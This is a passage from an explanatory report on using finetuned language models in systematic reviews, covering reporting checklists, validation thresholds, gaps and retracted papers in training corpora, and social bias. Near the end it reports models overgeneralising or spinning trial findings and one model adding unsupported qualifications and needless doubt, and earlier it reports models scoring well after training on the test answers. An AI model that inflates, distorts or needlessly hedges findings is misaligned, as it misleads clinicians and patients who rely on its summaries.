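Reviewers have much the same duties as in the joint statement. Developers should design and test their tools openly, explain when a tool works best and where it fails, and keep monitoring it after release. Organisations that produce reviews should write clear policies on AI and monitor its use. Publishers' work is also mainly about policy. STARDIT's *Responsible AI use in Evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* (2026), an entry in a public register of projects, lists helping journals and publishers to update their AI rules as one of the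 initiative's aims.

Thomas and Hair say developers should choose training material that suits the context, consider its size and composition, and be aware of its biases. The third document turns such concerns into questions for reviewers under five headings: the tool's purpose, data, validation, usability, and transparency and licences. *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, by Flemyng and Lenkewitz, lists the main questions. Reviewers should ask whether the training data match their topic and have known biases in language, geography, dates or methods. For privacy, they should check the terms on data protection and confidentiality, and whether the company will train on documents they upload.

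No question on that list covers unsafe advice or demeaning language. The list condenses a longer document, so RAISE may still address them. Thomas and Hair do include hallucinations (invented content) among the things to consider when evaluating a language model.

Another question is whether developers kept their training and test data separate. Flemyng and Lenkewitz illustrate this with two medical students, one who scored 95% after seeing a leaked exam paper and one who scored 68% without cheating. The finetuned models in the student-dashboard experiment were closer to the first student because they had trained on the test answers, so their high scores wouldn't validate them for a new question.

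A review team that finetunes its own model has the duties of both developer and reviewer. It has the advantage of knowing exactly which papers it used for finetuning, although it usually knows little about the original model's pretraining data. In *Right tool, right job* (June 2026), Flemyng lists reasons to reject a tool, including performance claims that come only from its developers. This reason applies to a team that trains a model and tests it alone, so somebody outside the team needs to repeat the test.

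### Checking outputs and validating a tool

RAISE 3 sorts uses of AI into five levels: acceptable, acceptable with human verification, acceptable after validation within the review, exploratory only, and not acceptable. According to Flemyng, all tools based on language models currently fall under "proceed with mitigations", which means the team must either have people verify the output or validate the tool within the review.

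Verification means checking whether the outputs are correct. For example, a person compares every withdrawal count from the tavoxine model with the trial report. Validation means showing that the tool performs well enough on this review, perhaps by testing it on a sample of the trials first. With five trials, a team might as well verify everything. With 500, most of the time saved would come from validating the tool and then checking less. Thomas and Hair recommend validation for screening, data extraction and quality assessment, and verification for tasks such as drafting text. Both depend on people noticing errors, and experiments can test how well they do so.

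RAISE appears to be stricter about synthesis. Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a summary of the April 2026 version by a company that sells review software, lists using a language model to combine numerical results across studies as "not acceptable". It also reports that RAISE advises against using AI to summarise findings across studies, because synthesis involves deciding whether studies can validly be combined and testing whether the result holds up, which a model does not do when it summarises text. The company warns that its reading is unofficial, but Thomas and Hair also say that "Summarisation is not synthesis" in their presentation.

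This position conflicts with that of Susnjak, who wants finetuned models to help with synthesis as well as extraction. The MedEvidence results are a reason for caution, since even the best model usually failed to reach the reviewers' conclusion when no single study supported it. Newer models may do better, but a team would have to show that before relying on one.

### How good is good enough?

Reviewers can't validate a tool without deciding what counts as a pass, and Flemyng reports that there is no agreed standard. CESAR, a Cochrane study that will compare AI tools with the usual methods in about 15 review updates, is one attempt to set one. It has two limits for each measure of screening and extraction, and a tool that crosses either is removed from the study. The first limit applies to the tool's measured performance, and the second to the favourable end of the 95% confidence interval.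 The second limit therefore removes a tool if even the most favourable value in that interval falls short.

| Measure | Stop if the result is | Stop if even the optimistic reading is |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies kept in screening | below 80% | below 95% |
| Irrelevant studies rejected at full-text screening | below 50% | below 60% |
| Sensitivity of data extraction | below 92% | below 97% |
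| Major errors in extraction | above 3% | above 2% |

The finetuned screening model for computer science teaching, described earlier, kept 31 of 34 relevant records, or 91%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 97%, so the model would stay within both of CESAR's limits for relevant studies. The sample of 34 relevant records is too small to rule out a true rate above 95%. CESAR's limits are designed to drop tools with little chance of succeeding, so a tool that stays within them may still not be good enough to use alone.

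These limits are useful, but they don't directly measure the three harms. An invented trial result might count as a major extraction error, but a sentence that identifies a patient would not affect any of the figures if the extracted data were correct.

Overall figures can also hide bias. Suppose a search finds 100 relevant trials, ten of them in older patients, and the tool misses four, all from those ten. It has kept 96% of the relevant trials but lost 40% of those in older patients. A team worried about bias therefore has to set a threshold for each important group as well as for the whole review.

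### The PRISMA-DFLLM checklist

RAISE and the joint statement cover AI in general, whereas Susnjak wrote PRISMA-DFLLM for finetuned models. PRISMA-DFLLM expands PRISMA 2020, the current version of the reporting guidelines, from 27 items to 31.

Item 16 covers the finetuning dataset. Authors describe how they processed the papers, the data format, any additional datasets, how they built the final dataset and how large it is. They could do all of this without mentioning that trials D and E are missing, because the item does not cover studies that are in the review but not in the training data, which is a serious omission when the model is meant to store the evidence.

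Item 17 covers the finetuning: which model the team started from and why, whether it changed all the parameters or only some, the settings it used and any later adjustments. The settings include the number of passes through the training data, which matters for privacy because repetition can make a model memorise text. The item doesn't cover that connection.

Under item 18, authors report how the model performed before finetuning, whether its results were stable across repeated runs, and what kinds of errors it made. They also report whether its outputs were "coherent, relevant, and ethically acceptable". The checklist doesn't define "ethically acceptable", so two teams could apply quite different standards.

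Item 31 covers ethics and law. Part b deals with copyright and permission to train on papers, and part c with compliance with data protection law and ethical guidelines. Part a requires authors to address the potential for the model's outputs to spread biases, include inappropriate content or violate privacy, but it gives no test, measure or threshold. Susnjak leaves bias audits and adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to provoke bad outputs, to future research. He rates that research as low in difficulty and medium in priority.

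### Two other reporting guidelines

*PRISMA-trAIce* is a newer checklist for reviews that use any kind of AI as a tool. Holst, Moenck and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews*, assembled it from existing guidelines, including TRIPOD-LLM, the language-model version of a guideline for reporting medical prediction models. TRIPOD-LLM is for studies about a model, so a team that publishes a new finetuned model and also uses it in a review might need both checklists.

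PRISMA-trAIce is more specific than PRISMA-DFLLM in some ways. Authors should state the origin, nature and preparation of any finetuning data, the share of AI outputs that people checked, and how they resolved disagreements. They should also describe any analysis of the model's bias or error rate, and the steps they took to protect private data. Under a later item, they should report the results of that analysis, including any figures. But the evaluation is required only "if applicable and feasible", so a team that did not test for bias could still comply.

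Holst and colleagues include no item on inappropriate output, perhaps partly because they left out items they considered irrelevant to a review, such as those on the patient safety of an AI intervention. Leaving out patient safety makes sense for a tool that removes duplicate records, but less so for a model that drafts a review doctors will read, since an invented dose for children is a patient safety problem.

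The checklist also lacks the endorsement of the PRISMA Executive, the group that oversees PRISMA and its extensions. Writing on the group's behalf in August 2026, Moher, Page and colleagues said in *PRISMA-trAIce* that Holst and colleagues hadn't followed its approval process, had given very little information about how they selected the items, and hadn't sought formal consensus among experts. Holst and colleagues had acknowledged the lack of consensus in their paper, arguing that a process lasting several years could produce a guideline that was out of date by the time it was published.

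Review teams are already using AI and need a reporting standard, but the PRISMA name suggests more scrutiny than the checklist has had. The letter doesn't discuss PRISMA-DFLLM, one researcher's proposal that also uses the name. Moher and colleagues say official PRISMA guidance on AI tools is coming.

### Turning item 31a into something a reader can check

Suppose the tavoxine team answers item 31a: "The model may reproduce biases, reveal private information or generate inappropriate content. The authors reviewed all outputs." This answer addresses every harm in the item, but it would be equally true of a good model and a bad one.

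A better answer is to report an audit, which is a planned test for a named harm. The team sets the measure and threshold beforehand. It could put the first three columns of this table in its protocol and add the results later. All the figures are invented.

| Harm | Test | Most failures allowed | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Ask about the drug's overall benefit in 50 different ways. Count answers that ignore the trials in older patients. | 2 | 47 |
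| Privacy | Ask ten questions about each of the 600 case reports in the training data. Count reports for which any answer gives details that could identify the patient. | 0 | 2 |
| Inappropriate output | Ask for a dose 200 times for groups that no trial enrolled, such as children. Count answers that recommend one. | 0 | 9 |

The model failed all three tests, so the team must also disclose what it did about each failure. For bias, the team explains that trials D and E were missing from the training data, and that reviewers extracted data from them by hand and calculated the overall benefit without the model. For privacy, the team removed the case reports, trained again from the original model and repeated the test. It had to repeat the test because some of the reports may have been in the original model's pretraining data. Finally, the team stopped using the model to write about doses.

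So that others can check its count of failures, the team names the exact version of the model and publishes the questions, the answers and the rules for counting a failure. It doesn't publish the answers to the privacy questions, because that would repeat any leak. An independent person could check those answers in confidence and report whether the count is right.

The size of each test matters too. If the team had tried only 60 of the 600 case reports, chosen at random, it would have had an 81% chance of missing both of the ones that leaked. Reporting "no leaks found" without the number tested would then have been true but badly misleading.

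The team still chooses the thresholds, and a reader may think two biased answers out of 50 is too many. But the reader can now make that argument, which wasn't possible with the two-sentence version.

### Does reporting a risk reduce it?

Reporting failures doesn't ensure that a team will correct them. A team could publish the whole table and still leave the church organist's details in the draft. Susnjak accepts a similar limit for PRISMA, which assesses how completely authors report a review but can't guarantee that the review is rigorous. A completed checklist might even give readers too much confidence.

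Supporters of reporting reply that nobody can judge a risk they don't know about. Cochrane argues that unless developers publish their tools' limitations and potential biases, authors and organisations can't make informed decisions about using them. Asking for this information also seems to have some effect, as Flemyng reports that some developers made information public after receiving enquiries. This is evidence of better transparency, but it doesn't show that the tools became safer.

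The reply works best for bias, because readers who know that trials D and E are missing can add them back and correct the inflated estimate of the drug's benefit. It works less well for inappropriate output, because a general warning in the methods section won't help a parent who has already followed the invented dose for children.

The reply is weak for privacy. The organist, who is the person at risk, will probably never read the review, and learning about the leak wouldn't undo it. If the team shares the model, it can't recall the copies. Reporting protects the organist only if a failed test stops the team from releasing the model. PRISMA-DFLLM has no such rule, so a team would have to write one into its protocol.

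## Do gaps in the training literature bias a synthesis?

A gap in a model's training literature biases a synthesis only if the missing studies had different results from the rest. The tavoxine model overstated the drug's benefit because it lacked the two trials that showed almost no effect.

Another invented review shows what determines the size of the error. It covers twenty trials with equal weights, and it measures effects in standard deviations of the outcome, a common unit in which 0.2 counts as small. The team can train on twelve of the trials, which average 0.18. Paywalls or licences rule out the other eight, which average −0.02. The average of all twenty is:

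(12 × 0.18 + 8 × (−0.02)) / 20 = 0.10

A model that learned the twelve trials perfectly would output 0.18, which is 0.08 too high. That error equals the share of trials missing (0.4) times the difference between the average of the twelve trials and the average of the missing eight (0.20). If the missing eight had also averaged 0.18, there would be no error, even with 40% of the trials missing. A team therefore can't judge the bias from the number of missing trials alone.

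A careful search doesn't fill gaps in the training literature. Suppose a librarian finds all twenty trials, and the reviewers read and include every one. The published review correctly lists twenty included studies, but the model learned from only twelve because licences kept the other eight out of its training data. Those eight results have to reach the synthesis another way, for example through extraction by hand.

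### Gaps that every review has

Some gaps affect a review whether or not it uses a model. Publication bias is one, because neither a reviewer nor a model can read unpublished results. If nobody has tested a drug in children or in a particular country, no method of synthesis can supply the result. *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025) points out that the databases researchers search tend to focus on English-language publications and richer countries.

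Reviewers often narrow the evidence further. The *Living Rapid Research Needs Appraisal (RRNA) for Priority Diseases Protocol*, a plan for an ordinary review, excludes any paper whose full text the team can't find. Reviews of language models have the same gaps. *Applications and Concerns of ChatGPT and Other Conversational Large Language Models* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) left out papers that weren't in English or that the team couldn't access. Although it is a review of bias, *Exploring Bias in Medical Applications of Large Language Models* (Rao, Boutrous and colleagues, 2026) plans to include only studies in English.

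### Gaps that finetuning adds

The main extra gap comes from permissions, because a library subscription lets a reviewer read a paywalled trial but doesn't necessarily let anyone train a model on it. Susnjak advises teams to use open-access papers when possible to reduce the risk of copyright infringement. This is sensible legal advice, but it makes the corpus less representative if open-access trials differ from paywalled ones.

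Software also can't collect everything that a person can read. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) reports two examples from meteorology. Wiley provides the text of older articles in the journal *Weather* only as scanned images, so a search can't match words inside them. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website refused requests from one AI tool, which found none of the society's 11 relevant articles without a library login. A team that collects training papers automatically could miss articles for either reason.

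Finetuning can also hide a gap that a reviewer would notice. A reviewer who finds a registered trial with no published results knows they are missing and can write to the investigators. A model trained only on papers has no record of that trial. Teams can partly fix this by training on register entries too, as LEADS's developers did.

### Do models favour accessible papers?

The evidence on this question comes from general models, not from models finetuned for reviews. In an early test, *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots the inclusion criteria of 11 published reviews on shoulder injuries and asked for matching trials. American authors had written 16.5% of the papers in the reviews, but 44% of the real papers that GPT-3.5 suggested and 33% of those that GPT-4 suggested.

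Chelli and colleagues' numbers don't establish the bias towards open access that they also mention. Open-access papers made up 27.5% of the papers in the reviews, 38% of those GPT-3.5 suggested and 36% of those GPT-4 suggested, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = .24). The geographic difference is much clearer statistically, but part of it may come from comparing different kinds of study, because most of the suggested papers were not in the reviews and many weren't randomised trials.

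Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found a stronger skew in a much larger test. He asked ten general models for references in four fields and checked 69,557 citations against scholarly databases. Depending on the model, 77–92% of the real citations were open access, compared with 50–55% of published research overall. The cited papers also had far more citations than is typical, with medians from 359 to about 1,130 across the models, compared with 50 to 100 across the four fields.

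Naser's prompts asked for "influential" or "seminal" work, which makes the citation counts less surprising. The open-access baseline is also rough, since it covers research in general and one of the four fields was AI, where free preprints are common. Still, every model differed from that baseline by more than 20 percentage points, which is hard to dismiss.

Access to articles matters even more when a general model can search for them. Al Kalbani and colleagues tested how well two coding agents, which can operate a browser, could find 102 known articles about a European weather pattern. They ran each agent with the same prompt before and after logging in to a university library. Codex found 42 articles before the login and 82 after it, while Claude Code found 15 before and 79 after. With the login, Claude Code still found only 39% of the articles from before 2000, compared with 93% of those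 from 2020 onwards. A login would not give a team permission to train on the extra articles.

In *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025) used a pair of general models to screen 7,741 titles and abstracts for a psychiatric review, keeping a record if either model marked it for inclusion. Of the 71 studies in the final review, the pair missed 30 of the 55 behind paywalls but only 2 of the 16 that were open access.

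The models needed only the title and abstract to make the decision, so the paywall didn't hide anything relevant. Godhwani and Benrimoh suspect that the models had seen more of the open-access papers in pretraining. If so, a gap in the training data can affect screening even when the relevant text is in the input.

Other explanations are possible, because older papers had shorter abstracts and were more likely to be behind paywalls. The pair missed 10 of the 22 studies from before 2000, 15 of the 25 from 2000 to 2009, and 7 of the 22 from 2010 to 2020. Age alone doesn't fully explain this pattern, since the pair missed a smaller share of the oldest studies than of those from the next decade, but nobody compared open and paywalled papers of the same age. Some papers classed as paywalled may also have had free copies that the researchers' software missed.

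These studies show which papers models find, keep or cite. None of them measured whether those papers reported larger effects than the others, which would bias a synthesis.

### Language and affiliation

There is little evidence on the effect of language. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, a systematic review, found one study of full-text screening, which covered 50 English journal articles, 50 items of grey literature (such as reports published outside journals) and 50 journal articles in other languages. The error rate ranged from 4% to 46%. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports that models perform markedly worse on texts that aren't in English. Even a team with a complete multilingual corpus could therefore get worse data from the texts that aren't in English.

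Bias from author affiliation has been tested better, though in peer review. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) gave general models the same papers with different university affiliations, such as MIT and the University of Gondar in Ethiopia. One model, QwQ-32B, accepted 21.4% of previously rejected papers when they carried a highly ranked affiliation and 17.5% when they carried a lower-ranked one. It rejected 3.2% of previously accepted papers with a highly ranked affiliation and 7.9% with a lower-ranked one. The results for authors' gender were mixed.

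A similar preference could affect a risk-of-bias rating, which should depend on how researchers ran a trial and not on where they work. Telling the model to be fair may not be enough, since *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites evidence that such instructions often reduce bias only superficially. Removing names and affiliations from the input is easy and probably safer, but it can't remove what a finetuned model has already learned about a trial's authors.

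### Retracted papers

A corpus can also contain retracted papers. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training models, for 38,422 retracted papers and found about 12,200, roughly one in three. The share was 48% in health and biology. For 79% of the papers in a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. An AI model did most of the checking, and Gracia co-founded the company that develops the measurement tool, but the data are public.

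Not all of these papers contain false results, because journals also retract papers for plagiarism or duplicate publication. Gracia found plagiarism in 11% of the notices and duplicate publication in 10%. A duplicate can still distort a review if the review counts the same patients twice.

Models rarely identify retracted papers as retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open general models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had received a lot of public attention. The models wrongly classed 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. These were easy cases, because the retractions were well known and happened at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Review teams finetune open models of this kind, so the problem can be present before the teams add any papers of their own.

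Chatbots also use retracted findings in their answers. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, researchers asked three chatbots 93 questions based on retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT used retracted papers in 74 answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind a question, so DeepSeek's low count may not mean it was better at screening out retracted papers.

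However, an error in the training data doesn't always change a model's output. Gracia compared a legal model with the general model it came from. The legal model's training data included EU laws with uncorrected errors, so he expected it to prefer the wrong wording more often. It preferred the wrong wording in 53.0% of 1,602 cases, compared with 54.6% for the general model. But a single wrong phrase in a huge legal corpus may have little effect. The student-dashboard models were trained on each answer about 1,650 times, and an error repeated that often would be much more likely to affect the output.

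Labels help when they are in the input. Gracia showed five general models the original and corrected versions of EU laws and asked which applied. They chose correctly 53% of the time without labels and 93% when each version was labelled with its date and whether it was the correction. Thelwall's models likewise identified eight out of nine cases where the title began with "RETRACTED:". Neither study tested whether labels in the training data would work as well. A team can avoid that question by checking its papers against a retraction database and removing the retracted ones before training. It would still have to handle later retractions and whatever the original model had already learned.

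### Social bias in medical models

Even a corpus with every relevant trial can teach a model unfair assumptions about patients. Rao and colleagues give the example of formulas that estimated kidney function differently by race. A model trained on papers that use such a formula may repeat it.

Recent tests have found differences of this kind in general models answering medical questions. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven chatbots which of two ten-year-olds was more likely to become obese. They told the chatbots that the children differed in only one trait, such as family income. The chatbots chose the child from the poorer family in 40 of 42 comparisons. Most also rated Black and Hispanic children as at higher risk than white children on most topics.

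Obesity is more common in these groups in the United States, so the chatbots may have been repeating population statistics. That doesn't justify the answers, because the prompt had equalized some of the conditions that cause the difference between groups. A filter for offensive wording could also miss such answers, since they may not contain any.

The results for urban and rural children suggest that the training literature may have an effect. Western models tended to choose the rural child and Chinese models the urban one, even though all the prompts were in English. But the models differ in many other ways, so the test can't show that their training texts caused the difference.

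The same paper describes a larger study by Omar and colleagues, with more than 1.7 million outputs from nine models. The models recommended urgent care or invasive treatment more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, without a clinical reason. In a review, the equivalent error would be a claim about a group's risk that the included studies don't support. These experiments make that error plausible, but they didn't test models finetuned for reviews.

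### What a team can do about the gaps

The most basic remedy is to list every study in the review, mark which ones the model trained on, and compare the two groups by language, country, date, type of patient and result. In the twenty-trial example, a reader with that list could see that the missing eight averaged −0.02 and calculate the right answer. But a list can't include trials that nobody knows about, and it doesn't change what the model writes.

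Adding sources does change the model. A team can ask publishers for permission, convert scanned articles to text, or translate papers. This is the best remedy when it works, but publishers can refuse, and text conversion and translation introduce errors.

Reweighting gives more influence to the kinds of study that are scarce in the corpus, so it can work only if the corpus includes some of them. Suppose the team gets permission for two of the eight missing trials and counts each one four times. If the two average −0.02, as the full eight do, the overall average is again 0.10. If they average 0.10, the result is about 0.15, because reweighting also amplifies whatever is unusual about those two trials.

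Reweighting is also less precise in training than in a meta-analysis. A team would typically show the model the scarce papers more often, but this doesn't guarantee that their results get exactly four times the weight in its answers. Repetition also increases the risk that the model memorises the papers, which outweighs the benefit if they describe identifiable patients.

A sensitivity analysis recalculates a result under different assumptions. If the eight missing trials average x, the overall average is 0.108 + 0.4x. The missing trials would have to average −0.27, a harmful effect larger than the benefit in the other twelve, to bring the overall average to zero. The team can report this without knowing the missing trials' results, but it must know how many trials are missing and roughly how large they are. The calculation doesn't correct any misleading sentences in the draft.

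Susnjak also briefly suggests algorithms for reducing bias, but doesn't test any. Rao and colleagues say the real-world effect of such methods in medicine is uncertain and warn that some can make bias worse. Their review should give a better answer, but they were still screening its 41,143 records when they published their plan in September 2026.

### Is a known corpus better than an unknown one?

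Supporters of finetuning can reply that a general model also has gaps, which nobody outside the company that trained it can list, whereas a review team at least knows which twelve trials it used. This is a good point. Gracia could count the retracted papers in peS2o only because the collection is public.

But the team knows only which documents it added, not what the original model learned from in pretraining. Retrieval offers the same advantage, because its document collection is just as easy to list and much easier to correct. The reply is therefore a stronger argument for finetuning when the alternative is a general model answering from memory than when that model is given the trials to read. In either case, the advantage is real only if the team makes the comparison and publishes it.

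### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have directly tested whether gaps in a finetuning corpus change the conclusions of a review. Researchers could take a published review whose trials they may lawfully use in full and finetune three copies of the same model: one on all the trials, one on only those a typical team could access, and one on a random selection of the same size as that accessible set. The random selection is needed because a model might do worse simply from having fewer papers.

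Each model would then estimate the overall effect many times, and the researchers would compare its estimates with a meta-analysis done by hand. In the twenty-trial example, random selections of twelve would average 0.10 over many draws. If models trained on them estimated about 0.10 and the model trained on the accessible trials estimated 0.18, the difference would come from which papers were missing. If the accessible-trials model also estimated about 0.10, it might have learned about the missing trials in pretraining. Testing the model before finetuning would help check this.

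The researchers would have to repeat the experiment across many reviews, since accessible trials may report larger effects in one field and smaller ones in another. They could also give an unmodified model the same three sets of trials to see whether retrieval has the same problem. A similar experiment on screening would be quick, because Yamoah and colleagues finetuned their small model in about two minutes. A team could train it with and without paywalled or non-English papers and compare which relevant studies each version misses.

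## Do models overstate the findings they summarise?

A model given every relevant trial can still produce a misleading review by describing the results more broadly or more favourably than the trials justify. General models have often done this in experiments, and the medical models tested have done no better. Nobody appears to have measured this in a model finetuned for reviews.

### One trial result, rewritten four ways

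Suppose the authors of trial D, one of the two tavoxine trials in older patients, reported their results carefully:

"Over 12 weeks, patients aged 65 and over had 0.2 fewer migraine days a month on tavoxine than on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among the 84 patients with the most frequent migraines, attacks were 40 minutes shorter on the drug."

The researchers chose migraine days as the main outcome before the trial began. A summary could distort these results in at least four ways.

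| Distortion | Rewritten result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped qualifier | "Attacks were 40 minutes shorter on tavoxine." | This was true of 84 older patients with frequent migraines. |
| Past result stated as a general truth | "Tavoxine shortens attacks in older people with frequent migraines." | One 12-week trial has become a lasting fact about the drug. |
| Description turned into a recommendation | "Doctors should offer tavoxine to older people with frequent migraines." | The trial did not weigh the drug against other treatments. |
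| Spin | "Tavoxine shortened attacks, and migraine days also favoured the drug." | The drug failed on its main outcome. |

None of these sentences contains a wrong number, so a reviewer who only checked the figures would pass them all.

Spin is wording that makes a weak result look favourable, and researchers used it long before language models existed. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, cite audits of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, which found spin in 47% to 71% of the abstracts, depending on the medical field.

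### How often models broaden a conclusion

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten general-purpose models with the original texts. The models were DeepSeek and several versions of GPT, Claude and Llama. They summarised 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from journals such as *Nature*, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles.

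Two researchers classed the conclusions of every text as restricted or generalised. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did any of the following:

- made a claim about a whole category without saying how many, as in "parental warmth is protective" (linguists call this a generic)
- reported a result in the present tense
- recommended an action

A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, classed 100 of them and largely agreed (κ of 0.79 to 0.95).

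In one of the trials, dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on their body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, and left out the 26 weeks, the placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalised conclusion. The summaries had many more:

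| Model | Generalised, after a plain request | Generalised, after a request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The study's best-known result is that the worst three models overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. That range comes from subtracting the original 20 from counts like these. DeepSeek's 46 gives 26%, and Llama's 93 gives 73%, so Llama broadened 73 of the 80 abstracts that had not already overgeneralised.

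Comparing only the totals can also make a model look more faithful than it is. Claude 2 produced 105 generalised summaries from the full set of 200 abstracts, close to the 108 generalised originals, but it had broadened 10 conclusions and narrowed 13. The later Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalised 40 of the medical abstracts, twice as many as the original authors did. Peters and Chin-Yee report no significant difference (P = .064), but this is weak evidence that the model is safe.

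One prompt was an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies. Across the models that received it, the odds of a generalised conclusion nearly doubled (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. The researchers tried only one wording of this instruction, so others might work better. Asking models to work step by step made no clear difference.

For the full articles, the human summaries came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which experts summarise new research for doctors. These were about as restrained as the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the human summaries. *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Utrecht University's press release about the study, reports this as "nearly five times as likely", which overstates the difference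 by treating odds as probabilities. If 30% of the human summaries had generalised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 68%, a little over twice as likely. The experts were also writing for other experts, and summaries from a university press office might have been less restrained.

### When does an omission matter?

A summary has to leave something out, so a missing detail isn't always a fault. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch adds that readers expect a summary to include some interpretation. He points out that the study measured departures from the original wording and did not test whether the broader claims were false. This is a fair objection to the press release, which calls the models' conclusions "inaccurate".

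The need to be brief explains only some of the changes, though. Turning "shortened" into "shortens" saves no words, and adding "doctors should offer" makes a sentence longer.

Grawitch's defence is also weaker for a systematic review than for a magazine article, because reviewers compare trials to decide how far a result applies. If the model summarises trial D as "tavoxine shortens attacks", it leaves out the patients' ages, and reviewers can't see from the summary that older and younger patients responded differently.

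An omission changes the conclusion if restoring the detail would change a reader's answer to the review's question, including whether the treatment works, for whom, by how much and how certain the evidence is. A summary of trial D can leave out the names of the hospitals, but not the age limit. A table could omit the trial's 12-week length if every trial in it lasted that long, but a doctor who might prescribe the drug for years needs to know the length.

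Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that how much a summary leaves out matters less than whether readers can recover the omitted information. A link to the trial report helps, but readers who don't know a qualifier is missing have little reason to look for it. Recovery is even harder when a finetuned model answers without retrieval.

### How readers and models interpret generic claims

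The harm done by generic wording depends on how broadly people read it. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and 50 runs each of ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The people and models rated 18 research conclusions on five-point scales. Some conclusions were generic, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", while others were in the past tense or had a hedge such as "the study suggests".

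Generic claims were rated as applying more widely than past-tense ones, by 0.36 points on average. Laypeople rated the generic claims 0.32 points broader than psychologists did and 0.48 points broader than biomedical researchers did. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points broader than laypeople did, and DeepSeek rated them 0.53 points broader. Both models also rated generic claims as much more credible than laypeople did.

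Overstated findings are hard for a review team to catch. A researcher checking the draft may read "tavoxine shortens attacks" as shorthand for one trial's finding and leave it in, while a patient may take it as a promise.

The researchers also asked people and models how best to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Only 6% of people chose the bare generic form, compared with 52% of ChatGPT-5's answers. DeepSeek usually preferred "this study suggests", as most people did, so the preference for generics isn't common to all models. The published version of *Generics in science communication* suggests that models may overuse generics because they overrate how credible generics are. The survey can't establish this, since it didn't ask the models to summarise anything.

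Careful wording seems to do little harm to a claim's credibility. Taken together, people and models rated past-tense claims as slightly more credible than generic ones, and hedged claims as slightly less credible.

### Spin in trial abstracts

So far the originals have been the standard for judging the summaries. But an original that contains spin is itself misleading, and a faithful summary repeats the distortion.

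*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 general and biomedical models on abstracts from 30 cancer trials. None of the trials had found a significant benefit on its main outcome, but every abstract made the treatment look better than the results justified. Researchers in an earlier study had rewritten each abstract to remove this spin. In a breast cancer abstract, for example, they changed the conclusion that treatment A was "at least as effective" as its comparator to say that it was "not more effective".

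The models rated how likely each treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. Their ratings were 3.38 points higher on average when the abstract contained spin. In the earlier study, spin raised cancer experts' ratings by only 0.71 points.

Biomedical models were no better than general ones at recognising spin. When Yun and colleagues asked models whether an abstract contained spin, biomedical models were right 63% of the time, open general models 64% and commercial general models 75%. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. In a second test on 150 abstracts from other specialties, the three groups scored 56%, 58% and 67% respectively.

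Even models that identified spin correctly more than 80% of the time gave higher ratings to the abstracts that contained it. The models also carried the spin into plain-language summaries, according to the three models that graded them, but no lay readers took part.

Asking a model to look for spin before rating the treatment cut the gap from 3.38 points to 1.14. It helped less in the second test, where GPT-4o had written the versions without spin. A review team could try this instruction without any finetuning. Models tested on MedEvidence were not sceptical enough of poor studies, and the instruction might help with that too, though nobody has tested it.

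### Do newer models still do this?

The overgeneralisation and spin experiments tested models from early 2025 or before, and no one appears to have directly replicated either experiment on current models. Grawitch tried Peters and Chin-Yee's three prompts on their own article, using ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models didn't reliably make the same generalisations, but he rightly treats a test on one article as an anecdote.

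Some newer models understate claims instead, at least when revising text. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked 12 general models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers to hold up under peer review. GPT-6-astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims and retracted another 7.9%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 15% and 0.2%.

When asked for scientific accuracy, GPT-6-astra also added qualifications that the paragraph did not support. It did not do this when asked only to polish the text. Two PhD students compared its revisions with the full papers and found that the claims it retracted were mostly real overstatements, but that most of the qualifications it added were redundant. Unnecessary doubt in a review can mislead too, for example by making a well-supported treatment look unproven.

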